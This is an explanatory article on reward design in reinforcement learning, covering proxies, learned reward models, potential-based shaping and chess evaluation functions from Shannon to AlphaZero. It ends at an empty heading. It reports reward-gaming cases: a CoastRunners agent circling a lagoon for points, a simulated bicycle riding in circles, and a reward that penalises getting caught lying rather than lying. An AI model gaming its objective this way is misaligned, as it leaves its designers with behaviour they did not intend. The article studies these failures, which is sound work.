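# Hand-designed proxy objectives and learned objectives for autonomous systems

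## What does a designer choose when setting a system's objective?

An autonomous system's objective is the quantity that designers build or train it to maximise. A chess program maximises its chance of winning, a video site's recommender may maximise minutes watched, and a chemical plant's controller may maximise yield minus the cost of energy. Designers can write the objective's formula and tune it by hand, or fit it to data such as ratings, choices and demonstrations. They also choose whether the objective scores signals that are available immediately or the distant result they care about.

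Most of the terms for these choices come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Chess is a convenient example for learning these terms because nobody disputes its aim.

### States, rewards and values in a game of chess

The state is the situation at a given moment, which in chess is the position on the board and whose turn it is. An action is a legal move. A policy is the rule by which the player picks an action in each state. The choice can be random, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) defines a policy as a set of probabilities over the available actions in each state. The reward is the number that the learner receives at each step. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, defines the reward function for chess as 1 for a winning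 state, −1 for a losing state and 0 for every other position. A draw can also count as 0.

Value is the total future reward that a player can expect from a given state. Under the rewards above, the player receives a reward only at the end of the game, so the value of a position is the probability of winning from it minus the probability of losing. If a player wins seven games in ten from some position, loses two and draws one, the value of that position is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, although the immediate reward there is 0.

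The queen in chess shows why reward and value must be kept separate. A player guards the queen because having one makes a win more likely, so the queen raises the value of a position but earns no reward. If giving the queen away forces checkmate, the player should do it, and the reward function above doesn't penalize the sacrifice. Philosophers would call winning a terminal goal, something wanted for its own sake, and keeping the queen an instrumental goal, a means to the win. Marklund and colleagues argue that reward functions often mix the two kinds of goal, whether people wrote the functions by hand or fitted them to data.

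Since most rewards lie in the future, a learner also needs a rule for adding them up. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, an introductory handbook chapter, gives the usual one, the discounted return:

r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …

Here r(t+1) is the next reward, and γ (gamma), which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. A chess player with this setting would have no basis for choosing between two moves unless one of them ended the game immediately, because all other moves bring a reward of 0. With γ close to 1, the player also gives weight to rewards far in the future. Barto notes that pursuing immediate reward can cut off access to later reward and so lower the total, as when a player takes a pawn and thereby allows checkmate.

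The reward function is usually a very small part of the program. *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, an essay on the neglect of the subject, illustrates the reward function's importance with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. If the reward were 1 for a loss and −1 for a win, instead of the reverse, the same training would produce a player that gets better and better at losing. According to the essay, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably devote a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximise it.

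### Who supplies the objective, and when its signal arrives

A chess programmer can write the objective in one line because the rules of the game define winning, but few other tasks have such rules. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports (2022)*, a policy paper on reinforcement learning, uses driving as an example. Nobody has a perfect definition of good driving, but everyone agrees that hitting things is bad, so engineers can at least reward a car for avoiding accidents. "No accidents" is then a proxy, a measurable signal that the system optimises in place of the result that matters. Van Roy adds that a complex environment may have infinitely many states, and no person has time to say how good each one is.

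A designer can also fit the objective to data from people rather than writing it by hand. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, writing at DeepMind in 2018, gave the main reason to do this, which is that users often understand a task only implicitly. People can recognise a good summary or a considerate driver without being able to write a formula for either. The paper proposed learning a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimising it by reinforcement learning. The network that is trained to predict how people would judge a behaviour, and so supplies the reward, is called a reward model.

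An outcome objective, which scores the end result, is usually closest to what the designer means, but it provides feedback late and rarely. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* compares a learning car to a student whose only graded assignment is the final exam. If the car receives its reward only at the end of an accident-free trip, it gets no feedback along the way about which of its thousands of steering decisions helped.

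Results can also take too much effort to check often, even when they are not late. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that has to throw out stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. The robot could check its choices by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask about every object during training. Both delay and the effort of checking are reasons for designers to use proxies.

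The two choices are independent of each other, which gives four combinations.

| | Scores something available at once | Scores the end result |
|---|---|---|
| **People write the formula** | Material count in chess: add up fixed point values for the pieces on each side | Checkmate; a piece of software passing its tests |
| **People fit the formula to data** | A reward model that scores each response of a language model | A model that predicts how satisfied a user will be months from now |

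The prediction of long-run satisfaction in the bottom right-hand cell is attractive because it is available at once. It belongs in the right-hand column because the result it predicts comes late. An objective's column also depends on whose aim is being considered. Passing the tests is the end result for a programmer whose task is to pass them, but only a proxy for a customer who wants working software.

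### Learned estimates and learned aims

Engineers use "learned" for two different things, which the table does not separate. A system may learn to estimate a result that everybody can recognise, such as who will win a game, or to guess an aim that nobody has written down, such as what a person wants.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes an early case of learned estimation in game programs. A simple program gives fixed numerical weights to pieces gained or lost, mobility and similar quantities, and plays the move with the highest total. A more advanced one periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to won games as opposed to lost ones, and plays on with those weights. This program learns its weights from data but not its aim, because the rules of the game still determine who won. Anyone can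 check its estimates by collecting the positions to which it gives a 70 per cent chance of winning, having it play them out against the same opposition, and counting the wins.

Marklund and colleagues give an example of the other kind. Alice has an AI assistant that learns her tastes by watching her choices. She chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she loves them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she eats them only for her health.

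A model fitted to Alice's past choices could predict all of them and still be wrong about her aim, because both accounts of Alice predict the same choices until she is offered the healthy ice cream. No rulebook determines which account is right, so the assistant has to rely on more of Alice's own judgement, either by asking her or by observing a choice for which the two accounts predict different things.

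An error in a learned estimate becomes apparent when the result comes in, whatever anyone thinks, but an error in a learned aim becomes apparent only if a person notices and objects. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives the example of a designer who intends to penalise a system for lying but can penalise it only when it gets caught, and so in fact penalises getting caught. Further judgement still helps, because a rater with more time or better information can correct a hasty one, and people often change their minds after living with the consequences of a choice. But these corrections also come from human judgement, so they may repeat the error.

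*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes a problem that arises when a system keeps learning its objective while it acts. Its actions can affect the people it learns from, who have biases and can be tricked. The paper calls a learning process uninfluenceable when the reward function depends only on the environment and is outside the system's control. A chess program meets this condition because the way it plays doesn't change what counts as checkmate.

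Some products have features of both kinds. A company that predicts its users' satisfaction six months ahead can check its predictions by surveying those users six months later. In that respect, it has a learned estimate of a known result. But more surveys of the same kind can't show whether the answers capture what the users wanted or what did them good, because that is a question about an unstated aim. Engineers can likewise test a reward model against ratings they kept out of its training data. A high score shows that the model predicts ratings accurately, but it doesn't show whether the raters' judgments were good.

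### Reward engineering

Hand-designed proxies and learned objectives share a weakness usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Once people or machines start to optimise a measure, it tends to stop tracking what it was chosen to track. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a 2022 paper, collects examples from both inside and outside software. Universities have rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. In a hardware experiment, an evolutionary search meant to produce an oscillator instead produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

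Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned of this danger in automatic machines as early as 1960. In one of his examples, programmers set a bottle factory to maximise productivity, and its owner may go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine learns to conduct a war. It would have to learn from war games, because nobody could train it on real wars, and if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. The second example is more instructive because the machine does optimise an end result, but that result is the outcome of the game, which is a proxy for the outcome of the war.

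Wiener's warning from these cases applies to machines that act too fast and irrevocably for people to interfere efficiently once they have started. With such a machine, he wrote, we had better be sure that its purpose is one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The limit to such machines is easy to omit when quoting him, but it matters because a bad objective in a slow machine with an attentive operator is a nuisance that the operator can correct. Wiener's cases are thought experiments, but his reasoning does not depend on any particular technology.

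Daniel Dewey stated the point as a general principle in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (2014), a paper for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence symposium *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*. He argued that as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the desired behaviour becomes more difficult and more important.

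There is some direct evidence that setting an objective by hand becomes more difficult as terms are added. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2024)* takes a control task with a main reward and adds one, two or three constraints on behaviour, each as an extra term with its own weight. The experimenters did not know the right weights in advance, so they tried seven values for each, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times that scale. This meant 7 settings for one constraint, 49 for two and 343 for three. Expert knowledge or a better search method can reduce some of the work, but the paper concludes that tuning by hand does not scale as the control problem grows. Mathewson also argues in *The reward problem* that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if a person has to program a new reward for every new environment.

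Amodei and colleagues make an argument that bears on both halves of Dewey's principle. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a large environment contains many such objects, and an objective that leaves them out implicitly gives them no weight. Greater autonomy also increases the potential harm. A system that only makes recommendations to a person can usually do limited harm, while one that runs an industrial process can do harm that people cannot correct. None of this measures how fast the difficulty grows, and Dewey's principle is best read as claiming only that it does grow.

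The same paper distinguishes a designer who has written the wrong objective from one who knows the right objective, or can evaluate it, but finds it impractical to do so often. Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems under human control, addressed the second case in Arbital's *Reward engineering*. He took the term from Dewey and used it more narrowly, to mean replacing an objective that is hard to optimise with a more convenient proxy that is itself produced by machine learning. One of his examples is temporal difference learning, in which a program learns to predict the future by predicting its own next prediction. A chess program that learns this way moves its estimate for the current position towards its estimate for the next one, so it can learn from every move without waiting for the game to end. Another example is the generative adversarial network, in which one network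 learns to produce realistic samples by fooling a second network trained to tell them from real ones.

Christiano thought the technique useful across AI and expected it to be especially important for controlling AI systems. One of the three control applications he picked out was making efficient use of human feedback when the designer has direct access to the objective but it is "just too expensive to frequently evaluate". His simple proposal for that case was to train a learner to predict human judgements and use the predictions in their place. This learner is the reward model in the table above. Its predictions can be checked only against further human judgements, if someone collects them, whereas the chess program's predictions are eventually checked against the result of a game.

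## Why reward steps towards a goal, and when does it backfire?

A chess program that learns by temporal differences can adjust its estimates after every move, but the estimates carry no information until some games have ended in a win or a loss. This happens fairly soon in chess, because even random play occasionally produces a checkmate. In many other tasks, an untrained system almost never reaches the result that earns the reward, and it has nothing to learn from until it does. Researchers call such rewards sparse. They usually add rewards for intermediate progress, which is called reward shaping.

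### How long a beginner waits

Suppose a robot starts in one corner of a grid of 10 by 10 squares and receives a reward only in the opposite corner. The shortest route takes 18 moves. Before its first reward the robot has no reason to prefer any direction, so assume that it picks one of the four at random each time and stays where it is when it bumps into the edge. It then needs about 600 moves on average to reach the goal for the first time. On a grid of 50 by 50 the shortest route takes 98 moves, and the random robot needs about 25,000. (A standard result linking random walks to electrical circuits gives the average as 2n²R, where n is the number of squares along a side and R is the resistance between opposite corners of an n-by-n grid of one-ohm resistors. For n = 10, R is about 3.)

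A grid is fairly easy to explore because a wrong move takes only a move or two to undo. Exploration is much harder when a task works like a combination lock, with one correct sequence of moves and a return to the start after any mistake. If the sequence is 18 moves long and there are four choices at each move, a random attempt succeeds about once in 69 billion (4¹⁸) tries.

The first success brings a second difficulty. The robot on the small grid has made about 600 moves, most of which did not help, and a single reward at the end does not show which ones did. Working this out is the problem of credit assignment. Q-learning, a widely used method, handles it by keeping an estimate Q(s,a) of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. After each move it updates the estimate:

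new Q(s,a) = (1 − α)·Q(s,a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′,b)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions b available there, and α sets how far each experience shifts the estimate. If all estimates start at 0, the first success changes only the estimate for the final move, because every earlier move led to a state whose estimates were still 0. If the robot then followed the same 18-move route each time, its second success would change the estimate for the 17th move, and the first move would gain a positive estimate only on the 18th success. Some methods learn faster by passing credit back over many moves at once, but they still have to use a single reward to assign credit to a long series of decisions.

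### Rewards for a learner with limited time

With unlimited time and a suitable learning method, the robot would find the shortest route from the final reward alone. The case for extra rewards therefore rests on the learner's limits, and Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave it a precise form. They separated the designer's aim from the reward that the learner receives. A fitness function F scores the learner's whole lifetime, for instance by counting its meals. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness when the learner is placed in environments drawn at random:

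r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

The history h is everything that happens during one lifetime to a learner that uses the reward function r, and E is the average over environments and chance events within them. One candidate is to use fitness, the designer's own aim, directly as the reward, so the optimal reward can't do worse than that, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does better.

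In one experiment, a simulated creature lived on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained one unit of fitness for each meal and none for drinking, but it could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Under the best one, a hungry creature received a reward of −0.05 when it was thirsty and −0.01 when it was not. Thirst therefore lowered its reward by 0.04 per step, although the fitness function did not include thirst.

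Every reward function that beat the best purely meal-based one penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Some functions rewarded not being thirsty so heavily that the creature drank too often and ate too little. An extra reward that helps at one size can therefore do harm at another.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a second paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reported a much larger gain. A creature searched three dead-end corridors for a worm it could see only when standing on the same square. Each time it ate, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, a creature rewarded only for eating averaged 1.1 worms, and one that moved at random averaged 60.5. A creature with the best reward function averaged 408.7. That function put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on a bonus for actions the creature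 had not taken recently.

The meal-based reward did so badly here because the creature's model of its world was wrong. It planned as though only its present observation mattered, expected worms where it had found them before, and got stuck. The bonus kept it moving through the corridors. This is an extreme case, and it is better evidence about compensating for a faulty model than about rare rewards in general.

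Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested a milder limit. The creature could see the worm, but they varied how many moves ahead it could plan, from 0 to 9. Eight moves were enough to reach the worm from anywhere. The bonus made no difference at 0, where the creature acted randomly whatever its reward, or at 8 and above, where the designer's own reward already produced the best behaviour. In between, it helped a great deal, sometimes as much as at least two extra moves of planning. Sorg and colleagues concluded that limited agents should often have goals different from the designer's, and that the right goals depend on the limits. If so, a reward tuned for a weak learner should be rechecked when a more capable one replaces it.

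To get these results, the experimenters scored every candidate reward against the real aim, in simulation, over many lifetimes. A designer who guesses an intermediate reward without making that comparison doesn't know whether it serves the aim. Barto's textbook with Richard Sutton, which Marklund and colleagues quote, advises against using rewards to tell a program how to reach its goal, because the program may achieve the subgoals without reaching the goal. I think this warning is consistent with the results, because it concerns subgoals that nobody has tested against the aim.

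### A bicycle and a boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture on shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

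The reward made riding in circles sensible. If the goal is distant and the circle has a radius of 20 metres, each lap takes the bicycle about 40 metres closer to the goal, for which it is rewarded, and then the same distance back, for which it is not penalised. Marklund and colleagues describe the bicycle as circling the goal, but the passage that Klassen quotes puts the circles around the start, so the bicycle was collecting reward for progress without ending up any closer to the goal.

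The other well-known case is a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play it. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

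The program found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way. It still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally. Circling was therefore the better policy under the given objective, and a more skilful learner would have had no reason to abandon it.

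DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as shaping rewards that changed the best policy. That fairly describes their intended role, but on OpenAI's account the targets were the objective itself, and there was no separate reward for finishing that they could have supplemented. The difference matters for whether better shaping could have prevented the failure.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can safely add. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. A learner that moves from s to s′ then receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

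F(s,s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem says that any policy that is best with this extra reward is also best without it, and the other way round. The reason is easiest to see when γ = 1. Along a path through four states, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on the path's start and end. If the path is a loop, s₃ is the same state as s₀ and the total is 0. A bicycle rewarded this way would lose on the far side of the circle whatever reward it had gained on the near side.

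With γ below 1, the extra reward over T steps comes to γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks towards 0 as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The learner cannot change where it started, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the policies keep the same order. A loop of T steps back to s₀ no longer adds exactly 0, because it contributes (γᵀ − 1)·Φ(s₀). But the extra rewards after the loop are discounted by γᵀ, so they add −γᵀ·Φ(s₀) and the total is still −Φ(s₀).

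In a small example from Klassen, without discounting, a cyclist can ride back and forth between four places in a row. Each such move gives a reward of -1, and moving from the fourth place to the goal gives 100. The table compares a bonus of 3 for each forward move between the four places with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for those places and 9 for the goal.

| | No extra reward | Bonus for moving forward | Potentials |
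|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight ride to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

The simple bonus and the potentials encourage moving forward equally. Under the simple bonus, riding forward and back gives a net reward of 1, so the cyclist can always collect more by making another trip before arriving. But the same trip gives -2 under the potentials, just as it would without any added reward.

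The general proof treats each state separately. Under shaping, the estimate Q(s,a) of the best achievable future reward falls by Φ(s) for every action in that state, so the best action remains the best. The estimate for any fixed policy also falls by Φ(s), so nearly best policies stay nearly best. In tasks without discounting, the proof also requires the potential to be 0 in the final state. A chess designer who used the material balance as a potential would give the program 9 points for winning a queen, and would have to subtract them if the game ended with the program a queen ahead. Otherwise the program might choose a draw with many pieces over a win with few.

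Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to such rewards. The bicycle's reward for approaching the goal, with no penalty for riding away, is an example.

The theorem guarantees that potential-based rewards leave the best policy unchanged, even if the original reward is flawed. If OpenAI had added them to the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon would still have been the best policy, because the score itself favoured it.

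The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. A potential that rose with distance from the goal would satisfy it but would steer an untrained learner away from the goal. Wiewiora explains why such a mistake is temporary in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no extra rewards but starts with the potentials added to its Q estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about the value of each state, and the learner needs time to correct a bad one.

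The ideal potential would be the true value of each state under the best policy. Klassen points out that the values left to learn would then all be 0, which would make learning easy. A designer who knew the true values would not need a learner, so in practice the potential has to be an approximation. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where each move earned a reward of −1, went as intended 80 per cent of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They reasoned that a move towards the goal gains about 0.8 of a square, so they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential. On a 10-by-10 grid, the starting corner is 18 squares from the goal, so its potential is −18/0.8 = −22.5. They also tried half that potential, and a harder grid where the learner had to collect four numbered flags in order, with a potential that rose as it collected them. Klassen concludes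 from these tests that potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards in practice.

Singh and colleagues object that preserving the best policy is of limited use to a learner that will never reach it. In one of their experiments, a creature lived for 20,000 steps among boxes that contained food only in the second half of its life. The best reward function made opening boxes slightly less unpleasant than doing nothing while hungry, so the creature practised opening them during the first half and was ready when the food appeared. A potential-based reward for opening boxes might have worn off by then, because experience gradually overrides the learner's initial estimates. The worm-hunting creature needed its bonus for its whole life. A designer who wants a lasting effect has to change the objective, and so loses the theorem's guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

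### When a means becomes an end

How much a lasting reward for an intermediate step can distort behaviour depends on the environment, and Marklund and colleagues built a very small one to show how bad it can get. They say that a proxy reward conflates reward and value when, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

(1 − β)·r + β·V*

Here r is the true reward, V* is the value of a state under the best policy, measured relative to the long-run average reward, and β (0 < β ≤ 1) is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the designer treats a state's value as though it were itself a reward. The learner is then rewarded for being in states that the designer has good reason to value, which might seem harmless.

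The example has three states: a common state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward M. In the common and intermediate states, the learner can stay or try to move on. Trying to move on from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, while trying from the intermediate state always leads to the goal. From the goal, the learner returns to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

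With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a learner that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. Each round therefore averages 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible result. The worst possible result is −1 per step, which the learner gets by staying in the intermediate state.

Suppose the designer tries to encourage progress by giving a reward of 1 in the intermediate state instead of −1. Moving on then yields 21 per round, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state yields 1 per step, nearly five times as much. A learner that maximises the proxy therefore stays there permanently, and its true result is −1. The intermediate reward is only a twentieth of the reward at the goal, but even a much smaller one would have the same effect, because staying yields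 more proxy reward whenever the intermediate reward exceeds εM/(1 + ε), which is about 0.20 here.

The same added reward does no harm if the goal is easier to reach. With ε = 1/15, a round takes 15 + 1 + 1 = 17 steps, so moving on gives 21/17, or about 1.24, per step under the proxy, against 1 for staying. The learner keeps going and gets the best true average, 19/17 or about 1.12. The threshold rises from about 0.20 to 1.25. The designer cannot tell from the added reward alone which of the two cases applies.

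In the first case, a reward of 1 corresponds to a β of about 0.10, and any β above about 0.06 is enough to trap the learner. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that in this environment, for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof uses M > 9/β² and ε < β/3, which for β = 0.1 means a reward above 900 and a probability below 1 in 30. These bounds are sufficient but not necessary, since the failure also occurs at M = 20.

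The learner in the example gets trapped because it is rewarded again for every step it stays in the intermediate state. A potential would prevent this. The designer could keep the true rewards, add 2 when the learner enters the intermediate state from the common state, and subtract 2 when it leaves for the goal. A full round would still earn 19, and staying put would still earn −1 per step.

Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment sensitive to this mistake. Some states have high reward but the learner cannot visit them often, while others have high value and are easy to visit often, but have true rewards well below the average. Their example is a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. A therapist may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer periods. A patient can only be cured once, and then leaves, but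 can repeat the short periods indefinitely. A system rewarded for the short periods might never move the patient on to longer ones. Its provider would presumably notice and correct this, but the system might then dwell on some other intermediate step.

The therapist example assumes a reward fitted to professionals' choices, which can mix means and ends just as a hand-written one can. The example is only an illustration, since Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state environment, and the paper leaves a more general result to future work. It also concedes that its definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a faulty reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of r and V*. The two features are still useful to a designer considering a reward for an intermediate step, who can check before training how often the learner can reach the real goal and whether it can keep collecting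 the smaller reward without getting there.

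## What did game programs show about hand-designed and learned evaluation?

In chess, winning material is an intermediate step toward checkmate but doesn't guarantee it, since a player can keep an extra queen for fifty moves without giving checkmate. Yet programs that chose their moves largely by counting material became stronger than any human player. The count did less harm than the bicycle's reward for progress, partly because a chess program uses it only to compare positions and doesn't collect it as a reward at every move. Programmers also kept adjusting the count and the rest of the program based on which version won more games.

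### Shannon's formula

A chess program can't follow every line of play to its end. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon estimated that a move by White and a reply by Black have about 1,000 possible combinations, so there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of 40 moves on each side. A program therefore has to stop after a few moves and use an evaluation function to estimate how good the resulting positions are.

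The program then uses these scores to choose its current move. Suppose that one move lets the opponent choose between a position worth +2 to the program and one worth −1. The opponent will choose the second, so the move is worth −1. The program picks the move whose worst case is best, a method called minimax search. Most chess programs use a faster version, alpha–beta search, which skips lines of play that cannot change the choice.

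Shannon proposed this evaluation function:

f = 200(K − K′) + 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′) − 0.5(D − D′ + S − S′ + I − I′) + 0.1(M − M′) + …

The first six letters are the numbers of White's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and the same letters with a prime are Black's. D, S and I are the numbers of doubled pawns (two on one file), backward pawns (left behind by their neighbours) and isolated pawns (with no friendly pawn on an adjacent file). M is the number of legal moves. The king's weight of 200 is high enough that no other gain can make up for losing the king. Shannon described the 0.5 and the 0.1 as rough estimates, and thought a real program would need many more terms.

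In an example chess position, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and Black has a king on g8, a knight on c6 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7.

| | White | Black | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | +5 |
| Knights | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Pawns | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Isolated pawns | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Legal moves | 20 | 17 | +0.3 |
| **Total** | | | **+1.8** |

White is ahead by a little less than two pawns. Suppose Black moves the knight to b4. Black's legal moves fall from 17 to 16, so the score rises only to 1.9. But the knight no longer guards d8, and White can immediately give checkmate there with the rook. The formula does not account for this threat, although a search one move deeper finds it. Shannon therefore wanted programs to apply the formula only to quiet positions, where no capture or check is about to change the game.

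### Checkers and backgammon

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that adjusted its own evaluation function, the formula it used to score positions. His *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a function with 16 weighted terms at a time, drawn from a list of 38 that he had written by hand. The program compared the function's score for a position with the score it got by searching ahead. It treated the search score as the better one and changed the weights to bring the function's score closer to it. It also replaced terms that contributed little with others from the list.

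Samuel fixed the weight for being ahead in pieces and did not let the program change it. Barto and Sutton's textbook explains that he needed something like this because the program received no signal for winning. A formula that gave every position the same score would have perfectly matched the results of the program's own searches. The fixed weight steered learning towards getting ahead in pieces, and only indirectly towards winning. The program became a better-than-average player, but practice against itself sometimes made it worse. Samuel could then help by setting its largest weight back to zero.

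Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, TD-Gammon, tied its estimates to the result. A neural network took in the position and estimated each side's chance of winning. After every move in a game against itself, the program applied the temporal-difference rule:

new V(s) = V(s) + α·[V(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the old estimate for the position just left, V(s′) is the estimate one move later, and α works as it does in Q-learning. If the estimated chance of winning is 0.60 before a move and 0.70 after it, and α = 0.1, the first estimate rises to 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.61. At the end of the game, the result replaces V(s′). A win counts as 1, so if the last estimate was 0.70, a win raises it to 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.73.

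TD-Gammon also passed part of each correction back to earlier positions, multiplying it by a factor λ for each move further back. With λ = 0.7, the estimate for the position one move before the 0.60 would rise by 0.007, and the estimate for the one before that by 0.0049. These figures are exact only for a program that stores a separate estimate for each position. A network adjusts weights shared by all positions, so one correction also shifts its estimates for similar positions.

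In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Tesauro reported that a version of his backgammon program TD-Gammon that saw only the raw board learned to play about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which used hand-designed features and examples from experts. TD-Gammon became much stronger when he gave it those same features as inputs. Its best versions thus combined features chosen by people with learned judgements of how much each one mattered. After 1.5 million games against itself, a later version lost a 40-game series to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Forty games is a small sample in a game with dice, but it was enough to place the program near the best human players.

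### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

Hand design kept working in chess for much longer. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, had an evaluation function with about 8,000 features built into its chips. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, wrote in *Deep Blue* (2002) that they had created and tuned most of the features and weights by hand. The machine examined up to about 200 million positions a second, so its search caught many tactical threats that its evaluation function missed.

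AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, had no hand-designed evaluation function. Its network produced two outputs, an estimate v of the game's result and a probability for each legal move. Training pushed v towards the actual result z (1, 0 or −1) by reducing (z − v)², and pushed the move probabilities towards those produced by the program's own search. The game's result was therefore the only training target that came from outside the program.

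AlphaZero trained for nine hours on thousands of Google's specialised chips, and after four hours it had reached the level of Stockfish 8, a leading conventional chess program. In 100 games against Stockfish from the starting position, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. In 1,200 games from twelve popular openings, it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the match conditions. DeepMind had given Stockfish a fixed minute for every move, so its rules for spending more time on difficult moves were useless. Stockfish also had little memory for the number of processors it ran on, and the version was a year old. DeepMind addressed many of these objections in a longer paper in *Science* in 2018. For the new match, Stockfish had more memory and three hours per game, plus 15 seconds for each move. AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000, lost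 6 and drew the rest. DeepMind reported similar results against a newer development version and against Stockfish with an opening book.

The remaining objection was that AlphaZero ran on chips that ordinary users could not buy, while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors. No adjustment fully resolves this objection, since the two programs were built for different machines. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, so its evaluation of each position must have been far better. But the match could not show that a learned evaluation was the better choice for a program on a home computer.

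Chess programs with hand-designed evaluation kept improving after AlphaZero beat Stockfish. According to the announcement of Stockfish 11 in January 2020, that version was 150 Elo points stronger than the one that had lost to AlphaZero, and it still used no neural network. On the Elo scale, a player who is d points stronger should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half, so a 150-point lead corresponds to a score of 70 per cent. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project to reproduce AlphaZero, beat Stockfish in two 100-game finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship, by 53.5 to 46.5 in 2019 and by 52.5 to 47.5 in early 2020. Stockfish won the next final by 53.5 to 46.5, still using its hand-designed function.

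### A small network in Stockfish

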